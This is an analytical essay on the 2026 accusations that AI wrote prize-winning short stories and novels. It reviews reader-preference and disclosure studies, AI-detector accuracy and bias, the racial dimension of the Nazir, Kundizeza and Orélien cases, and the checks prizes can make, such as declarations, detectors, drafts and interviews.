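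The newspaper had asked an AI to choose a piece of strong writing and write its own version. A blogger who took the quiz complained in *AI or Humans?* (2026) that some of the human samples weren't especially good, and that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them. FlowingData (2026), a website about statistics, pointed out that short, isolated passages don't have to stay coherent for long. The quiz also had only five pairs. With 86,000 readers, it measured opinion about those ten passages very precisely, but another five pairs could easily have given a different majority.

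In the first experiment of *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, readers rated short stories as better written and more absorbing if ChatGPT had produced them. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI* (2026) reports that the published version had 1,682 participants, who rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. These differences are modest and come from a few stories, so they support much less than the headline of Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) claims.

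The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence compared AI stories with flash fiction (very short complete stories) by established authors. Readers preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Lawrence warned that all the authors were novelists who probably didn't consider flash fiction their strongest form, and that models stay consistent most easily over a short length.

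The best evidence about longer reading comes from translation. For *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers compared human and machine translations of 8,000-word excerpts from novels. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 close comparisons of smaller sections. When they judged whole excerpts, they preferred the human version in 19 of 30 cases, which could easily be chance. The machine translations also varied more in quality within a book than the human ones did. A model writing an original story has more opportunities to go wrong than one translating, because it must also invent the plot and characters.

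A 2026 contest for openly AI-written fiction gives some idea of what people can get from models when they try hard. *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* describes the work as neither "slop" nor especially good, and adds that the same is true of much human fiction. Its author had only started reading the results and knew that the stories were AI-written, which can affect a reader's opinion. ChatGPT rated the work very highly.

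### What an "AI" label does to a rating

Researchers can measure how knowing the author affects readers by giving people the same text with different labels. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, is the largest such study, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. People rated creative writing lower when they believed that a model had written it or helped to write it, largely because it seemed less authentic. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works.

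Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable drop in ratings when readers were told that the author was an AI. They had Claude write two stories of about 200 words and told readers that the author was human, told them it was Claude, or said nothing. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. The AI-labelled stories scored about 4% lower than the human-labelled ones. That is fairly close to the 6.2% drop in the other paper, and 254 readers were too few to detect such a difference reliably, so the two papers don't really conflict.

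The label had a much bigger effect on how hard readers thought the author had worked. They estimated that a story took 148 minutes to write if the label named a human and six minutes if it named Claude. In every group, people who thought the story had taken longer tended to enjoy it more. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written, while AI enthusiasts showed little or no reluctance.

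How much people like a work can also affect who they think made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people tend to attribute unlabeled works they like to human artists, whether or not a human made them. A prize judge who loves an anonymous story may therefore be less likely to suspect that AI wrote it.

Labels may also have contributed a little to the disagreement over "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, who denies using AI and whom the Commonwealth Foundation cleared. The judges first read the story anonymously, and most of them presumably assumed a person had written it, while many of its critics read it after hearing that ChatGPT had written it. Both groups' opinions may have shifted accordingly, but the disagreement was probably mostly about taste, since a drop of about 6% is far too small to explain why one reader called the language "sublime" and others mocked it.

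### A contest with 41 blind-read entries

In *Creative Writing and AI*, Sowon Park (2026) describes the judging of the short story section in the 2024 contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Park was head judge, alongside the Americanist Stephen Rachman and the novelist Matthew Reynolds, a professor of English at Oxford. They read 41 student entries without knowing how each had been written, took notes independently, and then met to discuss their lists and add up their scores.

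Readers ranked the 41 stories before learning how each was written. People had written 16 alone, AI models had written four, and the other 21 were collaborations between people and AI. The four machine-only stories all finished in the middle of the ranking. A collaboration won, but about half of the entries were collaborations, so this is little evidence that working with AI helps.

The judges were also wrong about individual stories. MingXin Du spent 15 to 30 hours writing "Being Ashore Is a Trap" without AI, but all three judges felt certain that it involved a lot of AI because its English sounded odd. "Echoes of Steel and Flesh" sounded more natural, but its entrant generated all of it with AI in less than an hour.

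Park concludes that telling human and machine work apart is "virtually impossible". This is too strong, because the panel didn't make a scored guess about every entry, and frequent users of language models were very good at telling the two apart in the experiment by Russell and colleagues. But the mistake about Du's story shows that three literary scholars can confidently agree on a wrong answer.

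Park thinks the machine stories did respectably because models are good at what marking schemes usually reward, such as tidy organisation, description and realistic dialogue. The competition was also fairly weak. Most entrants had less than a year's experience of creative writing, and many of the human stories had the same predictable plot as the machine ones, with good fighting evil and a clear resolution. A story that ranked in the middle of this group might rank near the bottom of the entries for an international prize.

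### How a prize differs from an experiment

In most of the experiments, an AI text had to beat only one human text. If an AI story beat 58% of the entries for the 2026 Commonwealth prize, the rate at which trained readers chose the fine-tuned passages, it would finish about 3,280th out of 7,806, far below the longlist of fewer than 200. The real entries probably included more weak writing than the MFA passages did, so the story would place higher, but it would still have to beat many more entries to reach the longlist.

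A prize goes to the best entry, so the spread of quality matters as much as the average. A model that reliably writes decent stories but almost never an outstanding one could get good average ratings and still rarely win. The four machine-only stories in Santa Barbara fit this pattern, though four is a very small sample. A person can improve the odds by generating many stories and entering only the best, or by steering the model closely.

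Prize judges also read whole stories. A 450-word passage can show a voice, but it has hardly any plot and no real ending. *StoryScope* (2026) compared more than 50,000 AI-generated narratives with human ones and found that the two differ in their narrative choices, even when the analysis ignores style. These differences don't necessarily make the AI stories worse, but a judge who reads to the end can respond to them.

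The first rounds of a big prize might favour machine prose more than the final does. A tired reader with many manuscripts to get through may be grateful for a story that is clear and easy to follow, which is what general readers said they liked. But someone who reads hundreds of entries may also notice the same hums and lists of three and get sick of them. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because their judges worked in much easier conditions. Chakrabarty and colleagues, for example, paid trained readers $75 for every ten pairs judged on quality, and each pair contained at most 900 words.

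If the judges on a panel each have a different favourite, they could also compromise on a polished story that nobody dislikes. Adding up scores, as the Santa Barbara judges did, should help such a story, but the machine-only entries still finished in the middle.

### Which explanations fit the 2026 awards

The experiments make it plausible that a competent panel could pick an AI-generated story. Trained readers chose the AI passage about a quarter of the time even when the prompting was simple, so a few AI-generated stories among thousands of entries could well impress good judges. A panel's admiration is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a story. The judges in Santa Barbara also discovered that clumsy or peculiar prose is weak evidence of AI authorship.

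Several AI-generated winners in the same year are harder to explain. Pangram flagged three of the five Commonwealth regional winners, though all three deny using AI and the Foundation cleared them. Suppose Pangram was nevertheless right about all three. If one in ten entries were AI-generated and the judges had no preference, the chance of three or more AI-generated winners would be less than 1%. It would be about 6% if one in five entries were AI-generated, and 32% if two in five were. Three such winners would suggest that a very large share of the entries were AI-generated or that the readers and judges strongly favoured them.

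The experiment with MFA writers gives little support for a strong preference of that kind. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. So if AI wrote the flagged stories, it was probably a prompted model, and the trained readers usually rejected prose from prompted models. But the Commonwealth entries were due about a year after the tested models came out, and newer models may have written better fiction. The shared taste of a single panel could also help explain several such winners.

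A person working closely with a model could produce a better story than they would by prompting alone. Ruei-Jie Chang's collaboration with Claude beat all four machine-only stories in Santa Barbara, and a story written that way could still get a high Pangram score. But nobody has shown that any of the accused Commonwealth winners worked this way, and their denials, if true, would rule it out.

A single AI-generated winner, as *The Atlantic* suspected at the Caine Prize, would be much less surprising. But the author, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, denies using AI, and the trustees cleared him after examining his drafts.

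A prize could test its judges by adding a few dozen full-length AI stories to the first round, with the panel's agreement, and withdrawing any that remain before the shortlist. The 2023 Jiangsu contest did something similar, but with only one AI entry.

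## Whether suspicion falls unfairly on African, Caribbean and other non-Western writers

The three best-known accused winners of 2026 are Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe and Thélyson Orélien, a Quebec writer of Haitian origin. All three deny that AI wrote their work. The organisers of the Commonwealth and Caine prizes cleared Nazir and Kundizeza. Orélien, who admits using AI for research, lost his place on the Goncourt longlist and later his Quebec publisher. According to *Rentrée littéraire 2026* (Chauvin, 2026), he denounced a racist cabal within two days of the accusation. Several African writers later made a similar complaint about the case against Kundizeza.

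The rules of the prizes explain part of this pattern. Only African writers can win the Caine Prize, so anyone who accuses its winner is accusing an African writer. The Commonwealth prize picks one winner from each of five regions, three of which are Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. Pangram flagged the winners from Trinidad, India and Malta, but not the winner for Africa, Lisa-Anne Julien. All three flagged writers deny using AI and were in the group the Foundation cleared. Two of them won for Asia or the Caribbean. If three of the five winners were picked at random, an average of 1.8 would be from Africa, Asia or the Caribbean.

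Eligibility can't explain why Orélien was the one accused in France, where most of the season's novelists are not Haitian. One would need to know how many other autumn novels the anonymous account had tested to tell whether it singled him out.

People who call the suspicion unfair may mean that detectors make more mistakes on some kinds of English, that readers distrust unfamiliar styles and unknown names, or that prizes reward a formula for postcolonial fiction that a model can easily copy. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

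### Detector errors and language background

Kejera calls detectors biased against "non-standard" English speakers and links to a Stanford summary of an experiment by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. The researchers ran seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese forum written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, and about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

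Liang and colleagues suggested that the cause was the TOEFL essays' low perplexity, meaning their words were easy for a language model to predict. Learners with a small vocabulary tend to choose common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

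This warning was important, but it is a poor guide to the 2026 cases. The samples were small, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019, whereas Pangram works differently. Limited vocabulary also doesn't explain the suspicion of Nazir's story, because its critics complained about strange metaphors, which are hard to predict. English is an official language in Trinidad and Zimbabwe, so writers there are not comparable to exam candidates learning it as a foreign language.

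Later tests of commercial detectors found much less of a problem. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts the response of Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection and reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Commonwealth stories must have at least 2,000 words. In the Brussels test that Vauhini Vara cited in *The Atlantic*, Pangram made no errors on English written by non-native speakers.

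*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* analysed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It found no sign that the detector GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had to take an English test, more often than others. But in 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants, compared with 39% of domestic ones. If the error rates are similar, most of that gap reflects a difference in use. This would make sense, because international applicants' essays improved most after ChatGPT arrived. An accurate detector can therefore flag foreign writers more often than others, and somebody who sees only the flags can't tell this from bias.

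Some freely available detectors are much worse. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from zero to 100%. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so the detectors might have flagged those just as often. It did include versions that native speakers had professionally edited. The editing cut one detector's false-positive rate from 17% to 8% but raised another's from 25% to 32%, so writing more like a native speaker does not reliably protect a writer from being wrongly flagged.

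Dialect may matter more than being a non-native speaker. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four detectors on human writing in several varieties of English. By the paper's interpretation of the scores, one detector recognised 97% of samples in standard American English as human, 71% in African American English and only 35% in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Another did almost equally well on all three. The dialect samples were short, informal texts, so they are weak evidence about stories. On school essays, the most accurate detector recognised 87% of those by Black students and 86% of those by white students as human.

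Neither of these papers tested Pangram. The most relevant evidence about Pangram is that it flagged none of the prize-winning stories from before 2025. Of the 65 Commonwealth regional winners from 2012 to 2024, 39 represented Africa, Asia or the Caribbean. Together with the 25 earlier Caine winners, that makes 64 stories without a flag, so Pangram's false-positive rate on such writing is probably below 5%.

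A general bias against African, Asian or Caribbean English probably doesn't explain flags that began in 2025, because the prizes drew on the same regions in those earlier years and the bias should have shown up then too. But Pangram could misclassify a newer style. Prize winners may also be closer to standard English than the entries that judges reject, so a story narrated entirely in Trinidadian Creole would be a harder test. None of these results covers French, so they can't test Orélien's argument that detectors mishandle Haitian rhythms.

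### Unfamiliar styles and unknown names

Even an unbiased detector could contribute to unfair treatment, because people decide which stories to test and what to say about the results. The earlier winners' clean record is not evidence about whether those decisions were fair.

O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, thinks the suspicion of Nazir is probably right but expects such public accusations to harm writers whose style resembles machine prose, including non-native speakers. He also says tools like Pangram "do not work", which is wrong according to most published tests. But his worry doesn't depend on this, since people make the same mistake without software, as the Santa Barbara judges did with a student's odd-sounding English.

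The Global Voices essay, written from a Caribbean perspective, expresses unease about accusations based on syntax. It notes that Nazir used about 28 dashes in 3,385 words, or one every 121 words, and asks who decides how many are too many. It compares dashes and qualifications to the way Caribbean people talk, following long trails of thought before reaching the point. It also describes a Trinidadian student whose school treats perfect papers as AI-written, so she adds errors to get past the checker and then loses marks for them.

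Nazir says he dictates his stories, so habits of speech could well end up in his prose. But winding speech doesn't explain the sentences that readers mocked most, which tend to be short and aphoristic. O'Sullivan's example is "A story is a well." The dash count is hard to interpret without counts from other Caribbean stories.

A clearer example of a reader misunderstanding local usage appears in *Why Everyone Is Wrong About the Commonwealth Short Story Prize AI Scandal* (The Doomscroll Digest, 2026). The blogger complained that Nazir's story uses "bush" so badly that it might be foliage, a symbol or a person. A commenter replied that in the Caribbean the word means wilderness or unkempt land, and that Nazir personifies it as an American writer might personify "the forest". The blogger had mistaken ordinary Caribbean English for machine-made confusion. The blogger, who had followed the prize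 for ten years and compared it to Nigerian entertainment awards, was probably not a Western reader, but Nigerians can find Trinidadian English as unfamiliar as Londoners do.

But unfamiliarity can't explain Kevin Jared Hosein's reaction. Hosein, a Trinidadian who won the same regional prize in 2015, was livid that the Foundation stood by Nazir. He told readers that they had "human eyes" and would be the jury. He objected to the metaphors on grounds of craft, not dialect. He had no special access to Nazir's drafts, which the Foundation later examined before clearing the story. Still, his reaction shows that the suspicion didn't come only from outside the Caribbean.

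Unknown writers attracted suspicion wherever they came from. UnHerd's *Did AI Game the Commonwealth Prize?* found it odd that John Edward DeMicoli of Malta and Holly Ann Miller of New Zealand had left almost no trace online. Such reasoning probably does more harm to writers in countries with few publishers and literary magazines, because they have fewer ways to build a visible record. This could happen even if the people searching for names had no prejudice.

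Some of the commentary was openly about the writers' origin and sex. In *The Spectator*, Thomas mocked the shortlist as drawn "as ever" from authors who were neither European nor male. Two of the five regional winners, Nazir and DeMicoli, are men, and DeMicoli is from Malta, a European country.

### The postcolonial formula

Lina Abushouk's *How to read postcolonial writing* (Africa Is Country, 2026) makes the fullest argument about a formula. She argues that a language model asked for literary fiction set in the Caribbean will produce the most probable version of it, with dense atmosphere, hard labour, poverty and endurance. If judges admire the result, she reasons, they must already have had a fixed idea of what authentic postcolonial writing sounds like. She doesn't think it helps that some judges come from the Global South, because they may have absorbed the same expectations.

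Abushouk cites Amos Tutuola, the Nigerian author of *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* (1952), as a precedent. Tutuola asked the London publisher Faber and Faber to correct what he called his "WRONG English", but the editors left it uncorrected because they valued it as the voice of a primitive Other. Abushouk believes the Commonwealth judges made the same mistake and took incoherence for authenticity.

This criticism accuses the judges both of wanting something predictable and of being willing to accept nonsense. A story with a familiar subject and baffling metaphors can have both faults, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. The Tutuola comparison supports only the accusation about nonsense. That accusation also fits Faber, which had Tutuola's written request for corrections, better than it fits judges who may simply have liked the metaphors.

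The Doomscroll Digest gives a cruder recipe of regional folklore multiplied by a social issue such as femicide, plus descriptions of plants and animals. The commenter who explained "bush" pointed out that the plot isn't what a reader would expect from this recipe. Sita knows her husband tried to murder her, covers up for him and forgives him. A judge who wanted a reassuring message about violence against women would have had more suitable stories to choose from.

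Kejera tested the idea by rereading every winner since 2012. Kejera's own story, shortlisted in 2020, is about a Gambian woman who meets her country's former dictator in an American airport and wonders whether to punch him. Kejera was troubled by the thought that it might have been shortlisted for being "formulaically postcolonial". The winners do have things in common. Most are literary fiction with little plot and a lot of reflection, many characters long for distant relatives, and the stories tend to reveal their subject within two paragraphs. Kejera attributes the quick openings to first readers having hundreds of manuscripts to judge, a pressure unrelated to colonialism.

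Beyond that, the stories vary widely. One tells of a worker's suicide in Singapore in reverse order, another has a bird that takes the form of a woman, and a 2022 winner is science fiction set in a future dystopia. Kejera concludes that the prize has no formula, and also cites the researcher Tuhin Chakrabarty, who says that language models take expressions from anywhere rather than following genre conventions.

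This is better evidence than a recipe based on one story, though it comes from a single reader who had a reason to hope for this answer. It also covers only the winners. To find out whether judges prefer a formula, someone would have to compare winners with rejected entries, which the Foundation doesn't publish. Kejera's examples are mostly about form and genre, so they don't show whether the judges prefer lush, obscure metaphors.

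Postcolonial fiction is not the only kind that follows formulas. New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) cites genre fiction whose readers choose books by tropes such as "enemies to lovers". If a model can imitate a Caribbean prize story, it can probably imitate a romance even more easily.

Pangram flagged no earlier winners, but that doesn't settle this argument, because Pangram classifies wording and doesn't measure how conventional a subject is. A hundred people could write the same sad story about a village, and Pangram could correctly classify every version as human-written.

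If there is a formula for winning, the accusations are more unfair to honest writers, because someone who learned from past winners to write what judges like could be mistaken for a machine. According to Kejera, people also cited stereotypes about African life "common among outsiders" as evidence against Kundizeza. But a Zimbabwean can write such stereotypes too, particularly if foreign readers have rewarded them before.

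### The racial reading of the Orélien affair

The French argument is more directly about race. In the online outlet Blast, Kalache described software used as an inquisitor, a book world panicking about AI, institutions blaming an author to protect their own authority, and a history of people being too quick to suspect Black intelligence of fraud. Prévost (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien au test de Voight-Kampff*, similarly argued that technology had again been a pretext for discrimination.

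The complaint about institutions has some merit. The Académie Goncourt had thought well enough of the novel to longlist it, and both reasons it gave for dropping it concerned Orélien's conduct. In *Entre bêtise et racisme, la critique littéraire*, Mouron (2026) makes a similar complaint about critics, who he says praise and demolish books without reading them.

The Académie's response can also fairly be called "too quick". It came four days after the accusation, while the Commonwealth and Caine reviews each took about a month. It is harder to show that race was the reason. That would require a case in which the Académie was more patient with a white novelist who had similar detector results and a similar record of plagiarism, and no such case has come to light. The slower, more careful Commonwealth and Caine reviews also involved writers from Trinidad and Zimbabwe.

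Kalache wrote on 7 October, two weeks before Boréal announced that it had found traces of AI in Orélien's working files. The finding makes it harder to say that the suspicion had no basis, but it can't show whether racism motivated the people who spread it.

Tama Média's *Littérature : Mbougar Sarr défend Thélyson Orélien sans se prononcer sur le fond* (2026) includes a post by the Senegalese novelist Mohamed Mbougar Sarr, who won the Goncourt in 2021. Sarr wrote that it would be stupid and false to call every doubt about Orélien's novel racist, but that nobody should play down the racism mixed in with the doubts. He wanted people to defend Orélien as a writer and not only as a Black man. Sarr also recalled earlier suspicions that Black authors hadn't really written their books, and named Yambo Ouologuem of Mali. Ouologuem's prize-winning 1968 novel did contain passages very close to other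 writers' work, and critics still disagree about whether this was theft or technique.

Destiné (2026), in *Et maintenant, on fait quoi?*, was harsher on Orélien. A Black columnist in Quebec, she described the public attacks on him as a virtual lynching but refused to defend him. In the 2010s he had reportedly plagiarised writers from India, Colombia, the Philippines, Costa Rica and Cuba, among others, and she thought that taking their words to impress a Western audience should be enough to discredit him. Orélien admits some old plagiarism but denies that AI wrote the novel. Destiné argued that Black communities have enough honest talent that they don't need to protect him to prove a point about racism.

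## What checks a prize can make

The Commonwealth Foundation and the Caine Prize investigated their winners only after others had publicly accused the writers. Both organisations cleared them, but by then each writer had spent about a month under suspicion. If an organiser checks a story before announcing it, the writer can answer the same questions in private, and nobody else has to hear about a groundless doubt.

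An organiser can't check much without a clear rule, however, and several prizes have recently written one.

### The new rules

The Caine Prize opened for 2027 entries on 23 November 2026. It won't accept AI-generated or AI-translated stories, according to Opportunities For Africans' *The Caine Prize Award 2027 for African Writing (£10,000 Cash Prize)* (2026). Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, summarises the prize's AI Use Policy in *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). AI-generated text remains ineligible even if a person edits or rewrites it, but writers may use spelling and grammar tools. Under this policy, the prize would have to reject a story like Rino Takinouchi's Hoshi winner, which began as material from ChatGPT.

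The prize now considers only stories from the past three years, down from five. The new period starts on 24 October 2023, so every eligible story appeared after ChatGPT's release. In the 2026 round, some eligible stories were older than ChatGPT and needed no check.

The Caine Prize also promised to give judges guidance on raising concerns about AI, and to publish a process for reviewing future concerns. The process may be the most useful of these measures, because an accused writer will know what to expect, and a journalist with a suspicious score from an AI detector will know where to take it before publishing.

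The International Booker Prize, for fiction translated into English, requires a human author and a human translator. The Booker Prize Foundation's *The Bukhman International Booker Prize 2027 Rules & submissions* (2026) excludes books with "any text written using Artificial Intelligence technology". The chief executive's decision on eligibility is final, but the rules don't describe how anyone would check for AI-written text.

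The Bath Novel Award excludes manuscripts that generative AI has "originated, written, edited, or translated". The award is known for helping new authors get agents and book deals, and its *FAQ* explains the rule by referring to the standard terms of publishing contracts.

The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival has the strictest ban. Entrants to its story contest may not use a language model to generate, edit, revise or summarise anything, or for any other help (BCLF, 2026). One of its entry forms had this wording by 30 April, before the accusations against the Commonwealth winners. Global Voices called the ban "a bit idealistic", because even an ordinary web search now shows an AI summary at the top of the page.

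Delorme (2026) reports in *Pourquoi le Prix Goncourt veut désormais garantir une plume humaine* that the Académie Goncourt is considering a rule that only a work written by a human can win. The wording of the rule will matter a great deal, as the 2026 winner shows. Philippe Jaenada won on 3 November with *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*. The next day, Blick's *Philippe Jaenada assume avoir utilisé l'IA pour «L'Inconnue du quai de Javel»* (2026) reported that he had admitted using AI three times in the book and defended this as measured and controlled.

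*Philippe Jaenada dévoile les trois usages de ChatGPT dans son Goncourt* (Schwartz, 2026) lists the three uses of ChatGPT in Jaenada's novel: a hidden sentence, an answer from ChatGPT that the book mocks, and some technical help. Jaenada said he wanted to "play with the reader" (Euronews, *Le lauréat du prix Goncourt 2026 reconnaît avoir utilisé l'IA*, 2026). Most people would still call the novel human-written, but a faithful English translation would apparently be ineligible for the International Booker because of the hidden sentence and the mocked answer.

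A strict rule can also hurt people who had little to do with the AI. The Ockham New Zealand Book Awards banned AI-made covers for 2026, which excluded the latest books of two of the country's most respected writers. Publishers usually choose the cover, so the writers probably didn't choose theirs. The chair of the trust that runs the awards said the rule had to apply to everyone, regardless of their *mana* (standing), according to RNZ's *Top writers ruled out of NZ book awards due to AI covers*. The trust later let the judges consider both books but stood by the rule (New Zealand Book Awards Trust, *Book Awards Trust relaxes ruling on AI covers for 2026 awards*, 2025).

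### AI declarations

An AI declaration takes almost no effort to require. It mostly catches honest people who used a model without realising that the rules forbade it, and it doesn't catch anyone willing to lie. But it makes a later dispute simpler, because the organiser only has to show that the declaration was false, not how much of the story a model wrote. Boréal broke with Thélyson Orélien over his assurances without knowing how large a part AI had played in the novel. Orélien denies that AI wrote any of the sentences.

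The declaration entrants sign should name particular uses of AI. A writer whose dictation program passes each transcript through a language model without their knowledge could sign a general statement in good faith and still be wrong. BCLF requires entrants to write a statement in their own words at the top of the manuscript. This takes more thought than ticking a box, although a chatbot could write the statement too.

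The Caine Prize now requires a declaration from both the shortlisted writer and the publisher. The writer's is more useful, because a magazine that accepted a story in 2023 may never have asked how the author wrote it. The publisher's declaration should still encourage editors to ask from now on, though this is extra work for small magazines.

From 2027, the *integrity policy* of D&AD, a British design and advertising organisation, will require a senior representative of each company entering its awards to sign a card confirming that the company has disclosed all AI use. This makes sense for an advertising agency, where that person can question the staff who did the work, but a literary editor can ask only the author.

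### Detectors and consent

Running a detector on a shortlist is quick and cheap. At Pangram's standard price, checking 25 stories of 5,000 words each would cost $62.50. A good detector catches most AI-generated prose but can miss text that somebody has reworded, and it would probably miss something as small as Jaenada's hidden sentence. RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reported that all eight novels on the Goncourt's second list had gone through Pangram 4.

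The software could repeatedly flag the same honest writers by mistake if something in their style triggers false flags. The organiser should therefore withhold the scores from the judges until they have ranked the stories, because a judge who has seen a high score will probably read the story less kindly.

The consent objection that Farook raised for the Commonwealth Foundation in May is reasonable for unpublished work, because the writer may not know whether the detector company will keep a copy of the story or use it to improve its product.

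A prize could ask entrants to consent to checks in its entry terms. For example, BCLF tells entrants that it uses "various tools" to check whether they have followed its policy. Anyone who enters has arguably agreed to this, but the consent isn't very informed because the festival doesn't name the tools. Better terms would name the company that runs the tool, explain what it does with the text and specify who will see the result.

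Deciding what to do when a writer refuses is harder. If refusing has no consequences, anyone with something to hide will refuse, but if it leads to disqualification, writers who object to AI companies on principle must either go against that principle or give up their chance at the prize. Asking every writer at entry is still fairer than asking one writer after a complaint, when refusing would look like an admission of guilt.

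The Caine Prize needs a writer's consent before it scans a story, according to Entangled Text. This is generous to writers, because Caine stories are already in print and any reader can scan them without asking. The objection to scanning without consent is also weaker for Commonwealth finalists than for other entrants, since the Foundation publishes the shortlisted stories anyway. It could ask 25 finalists for consent in an afternoon, and it would not need to scan the other 7,800 stories.

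### Drafts and metadata

The simplest way to cheat is to ask a model for a story and submit the result. A long series of dated drafts is good evidence that an entrant didn't do this, provided the organiser reads the drafts as well as counting them.

Drafts can't prove that a writer worked without help. A writer can ask a chatbot for a paragraph in another window and type it in by hand, and the document will look the same as if the writer had written the paragraph alone. Drafts also don't show where the idea for a plot came from.

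Some honest writers will have no drafts, such as those who write on paper and throw the pages away, so missing drafts should count only a little against the writer of a short story.

Drafts will probably become weaker evidence as more prizes ask for them. An entrant who reads in the rules that the organisers may want drafts can have a model produce a few rough ones in advance. Emails to a friend or comments from a writing group will be more useful, because somebody else also has a copy.

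The F. Sionil Jose Young Writers Award in the Philippines announced such a rule on 13 July. The Varsitarian's *2026 F. Sionil Jose Young Writers Award adopts AI verification policy* (2026) reports that entrants must submit drafts, revision histories, research notes or similar material. But the rule quoted in the Inquirer's *The burden of human authorship in the age of ChatGPT* only reserves the organisers' right to request them, which would mean that most entrants will never be asked for a file that the first version requires everyone to prepare.

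In either version, the organisers may disqualify an entry that lacks "satisfactory evidence of predominantly human authorship". The writer therefore has to prove authorship, and could be disqualified for having kept no record of the work. The word "predominantly" seems to allow some help from AI. The rule also mentions "undisclosed" AI authorship, so an entrant who had help from AI would be wise to disclose it.

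Metadata helps test whether the drafts are genuine. An investigator can compare the dates inside a file with the dates of the emails it was attached to, and look for labels left by AI tools. Some word processors also keep a revision history, which may show whether a page was written sentence by sentence or pasted in all at once. Pasted text doesn't prove that the drafts are fake, because many people write in one program and paste into another.

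Examining a writer's files requires a specialist and is too expensive to do for every finalist. It is also intrusive, since the files may contain private notes or other people's messages. It suits writers who work on one computer and save everything there. An honest writer who uses notebooks or shares a family laptop will have much less evidence to show.

### Interviews and earlier work

An interviewer can ask about decisions that only the person who made them is likely to remember, such as why a character disappeared between two drafts. This could catch an entrant who has barely read the story, but probably not one who spent weeks revising an AI-generated draft.

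Global Voices spoke to Jarrel de Matas, an assistant professor at the University of Texas Medical Branch, who had recently judged case reports that medical residents had to present in person. Some of the presentations were much worse than the writing. That gap might have been a sign of AI, but plenty of people write better than they speak. An interviewer should judge what writers know about the story rather than how well they talk, so as not to penalize those who are nervous or have weak spoken English. An international prize may also need an interpreter.

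Talking to 25 finalists for half an hour each would take about 13 hours, plus preparation. A staff member could hold these conversations without telling the judges any names, which would keep the judging anonymous.

The organiser could also compare a story with the writer's earlier work. James O'Sullivan, quoted by Global Voices, suggests stylometry, which measures style by counting very common words such as "the", "and" and "of". Researchers compare those counts with the averages for a large collection of texts to produce a profile, which is a fairly reliable guide to who wrote a text. Unlike a detector, stylometry can test whether the same person probably wrote two texts.

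Comparing an entry's style with the writer's earlier books would work best for a novelist who has published several. A first-time writer has no earlier work to compare, and a single short story may be too short to give a stable profile. Writers also change their style on purpose, so a mismatch should lead to a conversation with the writer rather than disqualification.

### A shortlist of 25 stories

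Suppose a prize has 25 stories on its shortlist, 20 by people and five by a language model. The number of AI-generated stories is deliberately high. The organisers run all 25 through a detector that catches 97% of AI-generated stories and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, then ask the flagged writers for drafts. Assume that eight in ten honest writers can produce convincing drafts, and that one in ten people who used a model can fake them. These last two figures are invented, because nobody has measured them.

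On average, the detector flags 4.85 of the five AI-generated stories and 0.2 of the 20 human ones. The organisers therefore ask about five writers for drafts. If they exclude everyone who can't produce any, the number of honest writers they exclude is:

20 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.04

The AI-generated stories left on the shortlist are those the detector missed plus those with faked drafts:

(5 × 0.03) + (5 × 0.97 × 0.1) ≈ 0.64

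| Method | Writers asked for drafts | Honest writers excluded | AI-generated stories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Drafts from everyone | 25 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Detector, then drafts from flagged writers | about 5 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

*Average results for one shortlist of 20 human and five AI-generated stories.*

If the prize asked everyone for drafts and excluded those who had none, four of the 20 honest writers would lose their places. If it ran the detector first and asked only the writers it flagged for drafts, it would wrongly exclude one writer in 25 years. However, each shortlist would include on average about half an AI-generated story more than with the detector alone, because some people would get away with faked drafts.

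If the detector wrongly flags 5% of human stories instead of 1%, using it alone would exclude one honest writer every year. Asking for drafts as well would reduce this to one every five years, so this check is most valuable when the organisers don't know how well the detector handles the kind of fiction they receive.

The example is too optimistic about entrants who expect a scan, because they may reword their stories to avoid detection. If half of the AI-generated stories got past the detector this way, an average of 2.75 of the five would stay on the shortlist. Asking only flagged writers for drafts wouldn't help, because nobody would question the others. The organisers could reduce this problem by also asking every provisional winner for drafts before the announcement. If they did this routinely, the request wouldn't be an accusation.

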